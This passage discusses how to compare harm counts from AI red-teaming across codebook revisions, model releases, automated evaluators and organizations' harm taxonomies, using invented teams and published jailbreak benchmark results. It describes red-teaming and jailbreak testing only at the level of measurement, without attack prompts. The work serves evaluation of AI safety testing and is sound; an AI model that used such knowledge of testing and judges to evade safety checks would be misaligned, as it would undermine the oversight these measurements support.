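Redefining a code without renaming it is the change most likely to mislead, because the old and new counts appear on the same line of a chart. The small team published 20 successful attempts under harassment in its first round, then widened the definition to include threats. It had been putting threats under "other", where the coder has already found one. Under the new definition, the first-round count is therefore between 21 and 40. If the team had also narrowed the code, say by excluding insults to public figures, some or all of the original 20 might no longer qualify, and the count could be anywhere from 1 to 40.

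A code can keep its number, as well as its name, when its definition changes. In a table of product codes from Statistics Canada, code 1151433 covers "Cuttings and tree seedlings" before a revision and only "Cuttings" after it. ISIC's fifth revision reuses some of the old retail trade class numbers for different content. A program that matches old and new versions by number would join series that measure different things without reporting an error.

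A code's definition sometimes changes when coding practice doesn't. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a language model codes papers for the risks and mitigations they discuss, then reviews the list of codes. Its instructions are to redefine any code whose definition does not match how the coders used it. This can leave the counts unchanged because it brings the definition into line with decisions already made. The small team, by contrast, changed its harassment code to make the coder decide differently. Without a memo, someone comparing two versions of a definition cannot always tell which kind of change was made.

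When a team moves a boundary between two codes, whatever one code loses, the other gains. Their total stays the same, but each count alone is known only within a range unless someone had already counted the part that moved. On 1 January 1994 the Swiss district of Laufen left Berne for the canton of Basel-Land, taking 15,470 residents with it. Because officials count people by district, Hulliger could move exactly that number. A red team can do the same by recording finer labels than it publishes. If the coder notes whether each attempt contains a threat, the team can later put threats under any heading and recalculate the old counts in seconds. The labels help only if the team guessed correctly which distinctions would matter later, and each one takes coders time.

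### Several codes per attempt

If a team starts letting coders give each attempt more than one code, every count for the same attempts will rise or stay level, as long as coders still include the code they would have picked before. Each old count is therefore a minimum for the count under the new rule. The maximum is the total number of attempts, which is too high to be useful.

The increases are uneven, so no single factor converts the old series into the new one. In its first round, the small team gave its 80 successful attempts 100 codes, or 1.25 per attempt. Multiplying each main-code count by 1.25 would give 30 privacy violations and 25 attempts under "other". The actual counts are 36 and 20, because privacy violations were often a second harm alongside a more serious one, while the coder never used "other" as a second code. If coders mark a main code for each attempt, as this team's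 coder did, the team can continue the old series and publish the fuller one next to it.

### A revision with 500 attempts

The small team has not reread its first round, and its numbers are too low to show how several changes combine. A second invented team, larger than the first, has 500 successful attempts in each of two rounds and gives each attempt one code. In round 1 its version 1 counts were 200 for dangerous instructions, 150 for harassment, 100 for deception and 50 for other. The team then made several changes at once:

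- It replaced dangerous instructions with separate codes for weapons and drugs.
- It took threats out of harassment, the reverse of the small team's decision.
- It renamed deception "fraud" and limited it to deceiving people for gain.

It also reread all the round 1 transcripts and recoded them under version 2, a procedure known as dual coding. Each of the first four rows below shows where the attempts under one version 1 code ended up.

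| | Weapons | Drugs | Harassment | Threats | Fraud | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 80 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Harassment | 0 | 0 | 105 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Deception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Round 1 under version 2 | 80 | 110 | 105 | 45 | 120 | 40 | 500 |
| Round 2 under version 2 | 70 | 100 | 110 | 60 | 120 | 40 | 500 |

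The published counts show harassment falling from 150 to 110 between rounds, a drop of more than a quarter. When both rounds are coded under version 2, harassment rises slightly, from 105 to 110. The apparent fall comes entirely from 45 threats that were coded as harassment under version 1 but not under version 2.

The fraud count is misleading in the other direction. A reader who knows that fraud is the new name for deception would see a rise from 100 to 120, but under version 2 the count was 120 in both rounds. The rename also changed what the code covered, and the new name was the only sign of this. The code lost 10 of the old deception attempts, such as a made-up quotation that cheated nobody out of anything. It gained 20 attempts from "other" and 10 from dangerous instructions that explained how to run a scam.

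### Comparing at a common level

The team could have avoided one of these errors without rereading anything, by adding the round 2 counts for harassment and threats. Together, these codes cover exactly what version 1 called harassment, so the comparable counts are 150 in round 1 and 110 + 60 = 170 in round 2, a rise of 13 percent.

The weapons and drugs codes replaced dangerous instructions, but their combined count isn't comparable with the old one. In the recoded round 1 they add up to 190, not the old 200, because the 10 scam instructions went to fraud. Comparing 200 with the round 2 total of 170 would show a fall of 30, but the real fall is 20.

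To find which totals are comparable, the team can list, for each old code, every new code that could have received some of its attempts. Linked codes belong in the same block, and only the total of a whole block converts exactly. Here harassment and threats form one block. All the other codes form the second, because the new fraud code includes attempts from dangerous instructions, deception and "other". The second block's total falls from 350 to 330. The published counts support only these two comparisons, and the figure of 330 isn't very useful because it combines weapons with scams.

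A team has to work out the links between codes from their definitions, and if it misses one, it gets a wrong total without knowing it. For example, someone who believed that the weapons and drugs codes only divided up the old code would have put them in a block of their own.

The limits for individual codes in the larger block are very wide. Fraud could have had anywhere from 0 to 350 attempts in round 1. Equal shares give single but misleading estimates of 142 for fraud and 75 for "other", when the recoded counts are 120 and 40. A team using those estimates would report that fraud had fallen by 15 percent and "other" by almost half, when neither had changed.

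Blocks stay small if each new code draws on only one old code. The larger team could have kept instructions on running a scam as a separate subcode of dangerous instructions. The counts for weapons, drugs and scam instructions would then have added up to the old 200. This kind of revision makes counts easier to compare, but it keeps the old boundaries even where the team now thinks they were wrong.

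### Rankings, the residual code and the number of categories

Teams often use harm counts to decide what to fix first, and a codebook revision can reorder the list even when the data have not changed. Under version 1, dangerous instructions was the largest code in round 1, with 200 attempts. When the same 500 attempts are coded under version 2, fraud is largest with 120, followed by drugs with 110 and harassment with 105. Splitting a code moves its parts down the ranking, and merging codes moves the combined code up. In round 2, fraud ranks first with 120 if the team lists six codes, but if it combines weapons with drugs and harassment with threats, the two combined codes tie for first at 170.

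Harassment overtook drugs between the rounds, the only real change in order. The version 1 counts could not have shown this because they had no separate figure for drugs.

Teams sometimes treat a shrinking residual code as progress because it suggests that the named codes cover more of what testers find. For the larger team, "other" fell from 50 in the published round 1 counts to 40 in round 2, but all of that decrease comes from the codebook revision. Version 2 moved 20 attempts out of "other" and moved in 10 that version 1 had placed under named codes, and the count then stayed at 40. The net change of 10 hides the 30 attempts that moved in or out.

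An increase in "other" can be a sign that testers are finding new kinds of failure, but only while the codebook stays the same. If a team narrows its named codes, "other" will increase even without any new failures.

The number of categories in which a team found harm is even less informative. The larger team could report three named types of harm in round 1 and five in round 2, even though all five were present in round 1. Sometimes the list of categories limits this number before testing starts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe one red teamer who built on a dataset with 14 harm categories and another who drew up 22 before starting, and they argue that such lists lead people to overlook risks that fall outside them. Mattson (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describes 13 hazard categories, only 7 of which had tests, so no model could fail in the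 other 6.

Automated codebooks can change even faster. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) use language models to write a list of failure codes for an AI agent system from records of its runs, then to merge, add or relabel codes as the system changes. The method produced 13 codes for role-specific failures in a system of several specialized agents, and none in a simpler system that had no separate roles. The list is meant to help improve the current system, so it should change when the system does. But if the number of codes drops from one month to the next, the agent may have fewer ways to fail, or a model may have merged two descriptions of the same failure.

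A minimum size for categories can create a false trend even if the team applies it consistently. Suppose the larger team follows a rule like the one in *PROBE*, with a minimum of 50, and merges any smaller named code into its closest neighbor. In round 1 there are 45 threats, so they are counted under harassment, bringing it to 150. In round 2 there are 60 threats, so they get their own code, and harassment has 110. The team has used the same rule both times but gets the same false fall in harassment, this time because threats increased.

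### Significance tests across versions

A team that sees a count change will often run a significance test. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The calculation assumes that the team sorted the attempts by the same rule in both rounds. If the rule changed, a low p-value may only reflect the difference between the two versions of the codebook.

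The table gives p-values for the larger team, from a standard test of two proportions, each out of 500.

| Comparison | Published counts | p-value | Both rounds under version 2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 150 to 110 | 0.004 | 105 to 110 | 0.70 |
| Dangerous instructions, then weapons and drugs | 200 to 170 | 0.049 | 190 to 170 | 0.19 |
| Deception, then fraud | 100 to 120 | 0.13 | 120 to 120 | 1.00 |
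| Other | 50 to 40 | 0.27 | 40 to 40 | 1.00 |

Two of the four published comparisons are significant, but neither remains significant when both rounds use version 2 of the codebook. The decrease in dangerous instructions would not have been significant without 10 scam instructions.

A single chi-squared test on the whole set of counts does worse. If the analyst matches the codes as in the table and enters a zero for threats in round 1, the p-value is about 1 in 100 trillion, mostly because of that zero, which only means that version 1 had no code for threats. The same test on the version 2 counts gives a p-value of 0.64.

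The fall in dangerous instructions from 190 to 170 may still be real. The test gives no clear evidence either way, and a larger sample might settle it. But more data won't fix a comparison across codebook versions. With 5,000 attempts in each round and the same proportions, the like-for-like change in harassment would still not be significant (p-value about 0.22), while the false drop from 1,500 to 1,100 across versions would look certain.

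## What else changes between rounds and model versions

The larger invented team published harassment as 30 percent of its successful attempts in round 1 and 22 percent in round 2. When the team recoded round 1 under version 2, harassment came to 21 percent. The published fall of 8 points therefore splits into two parts:

22 − 30 = (21 − 30) + (22 − 21) = −9 + 1

The new codebook accounts for −9 points, and everything else that changed between the rounds accounts for +1.

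Recoding round 2 instead gives another, equally correct split. Under version 1, which counted threats as harassment, round 2 would have had 170 cases, or 34 percent. The codebook then accounts for 22 − 34 = −12 points and everything else for +4. The two splits differ because round 2 contained more threats for the new definition to remove. The team will use version 2 from now on, so −9 and +1 are the more useful pair, but the team should report which round it recoded.

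### The model, the testers and the coders

The remaining one-point change combines several effects. Between the rounds, the developer released a new model, the testers learned from what had worked, and the coders gained several months of practice. These effects could all be small, or they could be large and mostly cancel out.

Running the same prompts on both models helps to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of new prompts. Suppose the team made 2,000 attempts in each round. It sends the 2,000 prompts from round 1 to the new model, then gives the replies from both rounds and the rerun to the same coders, in random order and without saying which run each reply came from.

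| Prompts | Model | Successful attempts | Harassment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Old | 500 | 105 | 21% |
| Round 1 | New | 400 | 72 | 18% |
| Round 2 | New | 500 | 110 | 22% |

The first two rows use the same prompts, so apart from chance the −3 point difference comes from the model. The last two rows use the same model, so the +4 point difference comes from what the testers tried. The new model is harder to break, but the testers made up for it with better attacks.

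Harassment's share of successful attacks understates the improvement. On the same prompts, the old model produced 105 harassing replies and the new one produced 72, a fall of nearly a third. The share fell by only 3 points because other kinds of successful attacks also decreased. If every harm had fallen by the same proportion, the share would not have changed.

Coding everything together keeps changes in the coders' habits out of both differences. Without that step, which difference those changes affect depends on when the team recoded round 1. If the coders recoded it while coding round 2, any change in their habits since round 1 is part of the −9. If they recoded it before round 2 began and their habits changed afterward, that change is part of the +1.

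A rerun has to include the failed attempts. Some prompts draw a harmful reply only one time in five, so the successes in round 1 were partly due to chance. If the team reran only its 500 successes, the new model would look safer even if it were identical to the old one.

Saved prompts also favor the new model because the testers developed them against the old one. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, had a similar problem when it tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, to choose the strongest settings for their attacks and then included it among the eight models they tested. They warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the attacks may have worked better on that model as a result.

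Long conversations are even harder to rerun. A tester's third message responds to the old model's second reply, so it may make no sense if the new model replies differently. The team can replay opening messages exactly, but testers have to write new follow-ups.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues give a general account of when two success rates support a comparison. They start with a team that tries two attack methods on one system and gets rates of 65 and 40 percent. Saying that one method succeeded more often in this test is a description. Saying that it would also succeed more often on requests the team never tried is an inference. Saying that it is the better method is an evaluation, which depends on what "better" means. A table of success rates by itself supports only the description.

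The inference needs an estimand, which Chouldechova and colleagues define with a probabilistic threat model. The model consists of success criteria for which replies count as harmful, a distribution of goals (which harmful requests attackers make, and how often), and the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's budget and access. The researcher also needs a rule for combining several tries at one goal into a single result. A real test only approximates all this, using a human or automated judge in place of the success criteria and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals.

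Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. This fails if one rate counts single tries and the other counts the best of 392. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its estimand well. A biased judge or a poorly chosen list of prompts can break this condition even when the estimands match.

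One of their experiments shows that a setting not usually considered part of the attack can change the result. They tested two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 replies to each request at each of 49 settings of how randomly the model chooses its words. About 20 percent of individual replies were harmful at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful reply among the 49 rose as the settings became more random.

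A small calculation shows how both can be true. If two of ten requests always draw a harmful reply and the other eight never do, 20 percent of requests draw one whether testers try each request once or 49 times. If each of the ten instead draws a harmful reply one time in five, the single-try rate is still 20 percent, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 tries is almost 100 percent (1 − 0.8⁴⁹). More randomness moved the models from something like the first pattern toward the second. A developer that raises the default randomness in a new release could therefore cause a jump in harm counts for testers who retry each request, but no change for testers who ask once.

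Their example of poor validity is the set of 160 requests on which they reached 83 percent by repeated sampling. The requests came from an earlier study, which sorted them into 16 categories based on companies' usage policies. That study reported success rates of 80 to 94 percent for some categories when it sent the requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question in the adult content category about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two, with seven borderline. A high count for a category can mean that testers filed ordinary questions there.

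The argument also applies to harm counts, with the codebook as part of the success criteria. Two harassment counts estimate the same quantity only if the definition, the mix of goals and the attack conditions are the same. Fixed prompts at least keep the mix of goals constant. In open-ended red teaming, testers choose goals as they go, so the mix changes from round to round and nobody records the change.

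Researchers often can't correct for these differences afterward. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the data others had logged were too coarse to reanalyze. For a red team, the practical minimum is to record every attempt, including failures, with the prompt, reply, model version, settings and number of tries.

### How instructions steer the testers

Instructions tell testers what to look for, so a team that rewrites them changes the mix of goals its testers pursue. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, follow up Feffer's 2024 review of red-teaming practice by measuring how much the instructions matter. They first collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and listed 13 ways the instructions or setup varied. The instructions ranged from one line to more than 500 words,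 and some did not define what counts as harmful.

They then simulated red teaming with language models as the testers, starting with instructions from five real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each exercise's instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, giving 45 sets. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on how to make the poison ricin. The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, and an automated procedure refined them. They sent all the prompts to five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. After dropping failed runs, they had 20,812 replies, and another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged whether each attack had succeeded.

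| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / by subtype / by specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Naming a specific harm had opposite effects on different kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. It raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7 percent with the broad wording to 22.7 percent, but lowered it for autonomy from 19.2 to 15.3 percent. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, naming ricin cut the success rate for physical harm from 13.9 to 5.3 percent, probably because the model refuses such requests reliably. The kind of harm the instructions asked for mattered almost as much as the target model. A typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24,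 compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between target models. Both figures are rough because they cover only three kinds of harm and five targets.

The evidence is strongest for the level of detail, which the researchers set themselves. The examples and definitions came from the original instructions, so comparisons involving them rest on five texts that also differ in other ways. The statistical model doesn't account for differences between the 45 individual sets of instructions, so its p-values are probably too small. The study had no human participants. Feffer and colleagues replicated the main findings with a stronger model, once as attacker and once as target.

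This complicates the split into −9 and +1. Version 2 of the larger team's codebook has a separate code and definition for threats. If the testers read the new codebook before round 2, the definition may have prompted them to try more threats, or different ones. The number of threats rose from 45 to 60. Recoding round 1 can't remove such an effect, because the effect is on what the testers typed, so it is counted in the remainder even though the codebook caused it. A team that wants a clean comparison can keep the testers' instructions fixed for a round while the coders move to the new version.

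### Rare harms

A remainder of one or two attempts can look important when a category is small. Suppose a harm turns up in one attempt in 2,000 on both the old model and the new one. With 2,000 attempts per round, a round has a 37 percent chance of containing none and a 26 percent chance of containing two or more. There is therefore about a one in ten chance of seeing none in the first round and at least two in the second, even if nothing has changed.

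Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, or one in 174, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harm in 520 prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 percent. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts. For a harm that appears one time in 100, 299 prompts are enough. Kaur argues from this that benchmarks of ordinary size give good evidence about common harms and very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

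Comparing the harm rates of two models is harder than putting a limit on the harm rate of one. Kaur finds that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That figure depends on an assumed harm rate, because published estimates are scarce.

All of these figures depend on the trials being independent, and red-team attempts rarely are. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. Even separate attempts by the same tester resemble one another. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. If 20 testers each contributed 25 of the larger team's 500 successful attempts, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 500 attempts carry about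 as much information as 147 independent ones. The p-value for the published fall in harassment then rises from 0.004 to about 0.12.

A team also learns little from a failed campaign if its method succeeds against nearly every model. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 percent of the time. A failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rate for the safe model were 85 percent instead, a failure would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore wants teams to try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability and on one known not to, and to publish both success rates. The second rate is harder to get because someone first has to establish that a model is safe.

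### Coder drift in people

Coder drift is a change in how people or models apply a codebook whose text has not changed. A person who has read several hundred vicious insults may begin to pass over mild ones. Two coders who settle a borderline case may follow that decision for months without writing it down, so a new colleague won't know about it. Suppose that by round 2 the larger team's coders had become stricter and were putting one in ten harassment cases under "other". Their count of 110 would have been about 122 by their old habits. The remainder would be more than 3 points instead of 1, and nothing in the codebook would explain the difference.

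*Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, by Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues, shows how quickly coders' ideas can change. Two researchers and a language model independently marked whether passages from interviews with artists mentioned meaningful relationships formed through shared interests in the arts. They began with ten passages and a definition that covered connections made in youth arts programs. The model marked a passage that both researchers had missed, about a student who befriended the school janitor through poetry. The researchers at first disagreed over whether it counted, but after reading the model's reasons they decided that it did and widened the definition. In the next pass, the model left out two mentors who had bonded over teaching art. The researchers kept their own view and changed the model's instructions.

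Jiang and colleagues wrote the changes down, so theirs was a codebook revision and not drift. But it took only ten passages to prompt those changes, and a red team that uses a model's suggestions to speed up its coding may change its coding in the same way without noticing. If coders see the model's label and reasons before they decide, their counts will partly reflect the model's tendencies, and a change of model will affect the human counts too.

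A team can detect drift by mixing a sample of old attempts into each new batch and comparing the coders' new decisions with their original ones. The coders must not know which attempts are old.

### Coder drift in language models

A language model can code the same passages differently from one run to the next. Jiang and colleagues ran the same instructions three times on 100 new passages. Their published accuracy figures imply that the model marked 59, 57 and 58 passages, while the researchers had marked 51. The runs differed little from each other, but all three counts were higher than the researchers', so switching from human to model coding between rounds would have raised the count by 12 to 16 percent. The paper calls the model GPT-4o in some places and GPT-4 in another, so anyone repeating the coding would have to guess which one was used.

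The count can change much more if a team replaces the model or rewrites its instructions. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested five candidate evaluators on 921 items. The evaluators are automated judges that label whether a reply violates the benchmark's safety standard. The first three columns below give their results. The last two, calculated from those error rates, show what each evaluator would report for the same set of replies if 10 or 20 percent of them were truly harmful.

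| Evaluator | Harmful replies it missed | Safe replies it flagged | Reported rate if 10% are harmful | Reported rate if 20% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 29.7% | 35% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 77% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 18% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 23% | 27% |

Each reported rate includes both the harmful replies the evaluator catches and the safe ones it wrongly flags. A team that switched from evaluator 2 to evaluator 1 would see its harm count rise about tenfold on identical replies. When 20 percent of replies are harmful, evaluator 4 comes close to the true rate only because the number of harmful replies it misses nearly equals the number of safe ones it wrongly flags.

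Goel and colleagues don't say what the error percentages are shares of. They can't be shares of all replies, because then 84.8 percent of the replies would have to be harmful and 75.9 percent of the same replies safe. Maple and colleagues, who use the same terms for the benchmark's next version, define them as shares of the truly harmful and the truly safe replies.

MLCommons chose evaluator 1 as the best balance, preferring an evaluator that misses few harmful replies. MLCommons warns in its FAQ that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

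### Correcting for a classifier's errors

If a team knows its evaluator's error rates, it can work backward from the reported rate to the true one:

true rate = (reported rate − share of safe replies flagged) / (1 − share of harmful replies missed − share of safe replies flagged)

For evaluator 1 and a reported rate of 40.3 percent, this gives (0.403 − 0.297) / (1 − 0.171 − 0.297) = 0.106 / 0.532, or 20 percent. Because the denominator is about one half, each point of change in the true rate changes the reported rate by about half a point. A doubling of the true rate from 10 to 20 percent would therefore raise the reported rate only from 35 to 40 percent.

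The correction magnifies mistakes in the error rates. If the evaluator actually flags 27.7 percent of safe replies instead of 29.7 percent, the same reported rate becomes 23 percent after correction.

The correction fails on MLCommons's own results. Maple and colleagues report that the evaluator in version 1.0 misses 16.4 percent of harmful replies and flags 37.9 percent of safe ones, so it should flag at least 37.9 percent of any set of replies, even if all of them are safe. Yet the benchmark's reported harm rates are 11.08 percent for plain requests and 18.65 percent under attack, and correcting them gives negative numbers. The baseline rate in version 0.5, about 20 percent, is also lower than the 29.7 percent of safe replies that its evaluator flags.

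The most likely explanation is that the replies used to measure the errors were harder to judge than the replies in the benchmark itself. For version 1.0, people labeled 859 replies to attack prompts, many of them in unusual formats. A plain refusal is much easier to recognize. The labels are also imperfect. In a sample of 40, nine reviewers agreed well on whether a reply was harmful (0.88), but less well on whether it treated the harm as acceptable (0.54) or gave usable help (0.63). A single reviewer labeled the rest. A red team that wants to correct its counts should have people check a random sample from the same round rather than use error rates measured on other data.

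A red team should also check the judge's accuracy on each model separately. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both produce harm half of the time, with a judge that is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. The judge flags 60 percent of the first system's replies and 46 percent of the second's, because it more often raises false alarms on the first and misses harm in the second. They also cite a case in which two automated judges often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. A new model release may refuse in a new way, and an unchanged judge can then report a change in harm that did not happen.

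False alarms distort the counts of rare harms most. Suppose 5 of 500 attempts involve a harm, and a model coder finds all 5 but also wrongly assigns that code to 2 percent of the other 495. The count is about 15, of which about 10 are false alarms. If a new version of the coder makes half as many false alarms, the count falls to about 10, though the number of true cases is still 5.

### Successive releases

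Developers describe safety tests in the system cards or model cards they publish with new models. Readers compare one card with the next, but the cards often leave out information needed for a comparison. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm measure with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

Anthropic reported in its card for Claude 2 that the model gave a reply more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It had scored five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than replies. Kaur points out that readers cannot calculate the rate per reply from the card. If a later card gave a rate per reply, they could not tell whether the newer model was safer.

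The two versions of the MLCommons benchmark are easier to examine because both reports are detailed. The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap, the drop in the share of safe replies under attack. The gap was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5, in October 2025, and 7.6 points in version 1.0 a year later. Maple and colleagues say the difference is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and evaluator had all changed.

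The list of categories had also lost one of its 12 entries, specialized advice. Leaving that category out of the version 0.5 results moves the average gap from 19.81 to 19.77 points, so the shorter list explains almost none of the 12-point fall.

The choice of models probably explains much more of the fall. Version 0.5 tested 39 models and version 1.0 tested eight. The three smaller models of those eight had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier figure, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. But three models is a very small group, and the other changes could have raised or lowered their average. The reports don't include results for the old requests on the new models, or for the old evaluator on the new replies, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the rest of the fall.

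Individual categories changed in ways that the overall figure doesn't show. On plain requests, the share of unsafe replies about violent crimes fell from 24.8 percent in version 0.5 to 1.6 percent in version 1.0, which moved the category from third-worst to best. The share for hate rose from 11.1 to 17.7 percent. Part of the reason may be that MLCommons chose the requests for version 1.0 by a new procedure, which favored requests that most of 12 screening models had answered safely, as long as at least two had not. The 1.6 percent figure is also based on only three unsafe replies out of 192, from 24 requests to eight models.

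## Comparing counts between organizations

MLCommons published the category lists for both versions of its jailbreak benchmark, so readers could see that specialized advice had dropped out. Readers who compare two organizations have less to go on. Neither organization's codebook developed from the other's, so there is no change log or set of memos explaining how one became the other.

The transcripts that might settle a question are often private. MLCommons also runs a safety benchmark for chat systems called AILuminate, and Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe its version 1.0 in *AILUMINATE*. They released 10 percent of the practice prompts and offer the rest on request. They keep the official test prompts and details of the models that judge the replies secret so that developers can't tune their systems to pass. This precaution is sensible, but an outsider who wants to know how MLCommons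 treats a borderline reply has to rely mostly on the written rules.

Organizations also draw category boundaries for different purposes. The small invented team split privacy violations in two because deleting a record would stop a leak but not a guess. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a minimum standard for chat systems in any country, and they have a single privacy category. It covers sensitive, non-public information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address or a bank account number, so the guessed pregnancy probably wouldn't count.

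### Kinds of match

An analyst matches two codebooks by comparing their codes in pairs. The table lists the possible results when organization A wants to know how many of its own attempts organization B would have put under one of B's codes.

| Match | Cases the two codes share | What A's count gives for B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All of both | The exact count |
| Narrower | All of A's, some of B's | A minimum |
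| Broader | Some of A's, all of B's | A maximum |
| Overlapping | Some of each | Neither |
| None | None | Nothing |

A narrower match from A to B is a broader match from B to A, so a correspondence table has to state its direction. The last column describes only A's data, so it doesn't show how many such cases B's testers would have found, even for an exact match.

### Published categories side by side

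The next table shows where cases from three published exercises would fall under AILuminate's rules. The exercises are the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues on red-teaming instructions, IMDA's Singapore challenge, and Anthropic's 2022 data, represented by its five most common tags. The placements are based on the wording of the categories, not on recoded transcripts.

| Exercise | Its category | Where AILuminate would put the cases | Match |
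|---|---|---|---|
| Feffer and colleagues | Physical harm | Violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons and others | Overlapping with several |
| Feffer and colleagues | Psychological harm | Hate, or nonviolent crimes if the reply helps with psychological abuse; otherwise nowhere | Overlapping |
| Feffer and colleagues | Harm to autonomy | Nonviolent crimes if the reply helps with intimidation or forced labor; otherwise mostly nowhere | Largely none |
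| IMDA | Stereotypes about social groups | Hate, if the reply demeans people; otherwise nowhere | Largely none |
| Anthropic | Discrimination and injustice | Hate, or nowhere | Overlapping |
| Anthropic | Hate speech and offensive language | Hate; nowhere for plain swearing | Overlapping |
| Anthropic | Violence and incitement | Violent crimes; nowhere for a violent scene in a story | Overlapping |
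| Anthropic | Non-violent unethical behavior | Nonviolent crimes; nowhere for legal lying and cheating | Overlapping |
| Anthropic | Bullying and harassment | Nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes or hate; nowhere for an insult about someone's job | Overlapping |

None of the nine has an exact match. All five Anthropic tags include cases that AILuminate allows, so the two organizations disagree about both which replies are failures and how to categorize them.

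Stereotypes are the hardest category to compare. MLCommons leaves bias out of its benchmark because, it says, bias takes a longer context or repeated interactions to show up. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study that could lead to a bias test. The study sends a system pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and compares how positive the two replies are. Even if MLCommons added such a test, it would measure differences between pairs of replies, whereas IMDA counted individual successful prompts.

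Two projects can easily have exactly the same categories if one copies the other's list. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) kept AILuminate's 12 categories for version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark to compare replies to plain requests with replies under attack in each category.

Two organizations can use the same category names and still count different things under them. Failure First's *AILuminate Taxonomy Mapping Rationale* maps 117 of that project's own harm labels to AILuminate's 12 categories. The page has no named author or date and is not an authority on what AILuminate covers. At least one of its mappings is wrong. It puts animal abuse under nonviolent crimes, claiming that AILuminate has no place for it, but Ghosh and colleagues list violence toward animals under violent crimes. It also puts requests for military instructions under indiscriminate weapons,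 a category that Ghosh and colleagues limit to the creation of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. Its most careful decision was to leave six collections of prompts unmapped, mostly because their labels described attack techniques or gave no stable type of harm.

Third-party summaries can also introduce errors. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, describes the 12 categories on its page *MLCommons AILuminate* but prints the definition of hate under privacy. An analyst working from that page would map insults about religion to privacy.

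### Building a correspondence table

Suppose the larger invented team wants to restate its round 1 counts in AILuminate's categories. It first fixes which versions to compare, here version 2 of its own codebook and version 1.0 of AILuminate. For each of the team's codes, the analyst then reads the definitions and exclusions in both documents and lists every AILuminate category that at least one case could fall under, adding "nowhere" if a case could fit none of them. Finally, the analyst tests the draft mapping on transcripts near the category boundaries, because real replies match less cleanly than the names and definitions suggest.

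| Team's code | Round 1 count | AILuminate category | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 110 | Nonviolent crimes | Narrower |
| Threats | 45 | Nonviolent crimes | Narrower |
| Fraud | 120 | Nonviolent crimes | Narrower |
| Weapons | 80 | Indiscriminate weapons | Broader |
| Weapons | | Nonviolent crimes (illegal firearms) | Overlapping |
| Weapons | | Violent crimes (help with an attack) | Overlapping |
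| Harassment | 105 | Hate, defamation, sex-related crimes, nonviolent crimes or nowhere | Overlapping |
| Other | 40 | Almost any category, or nowhere | Unknown |

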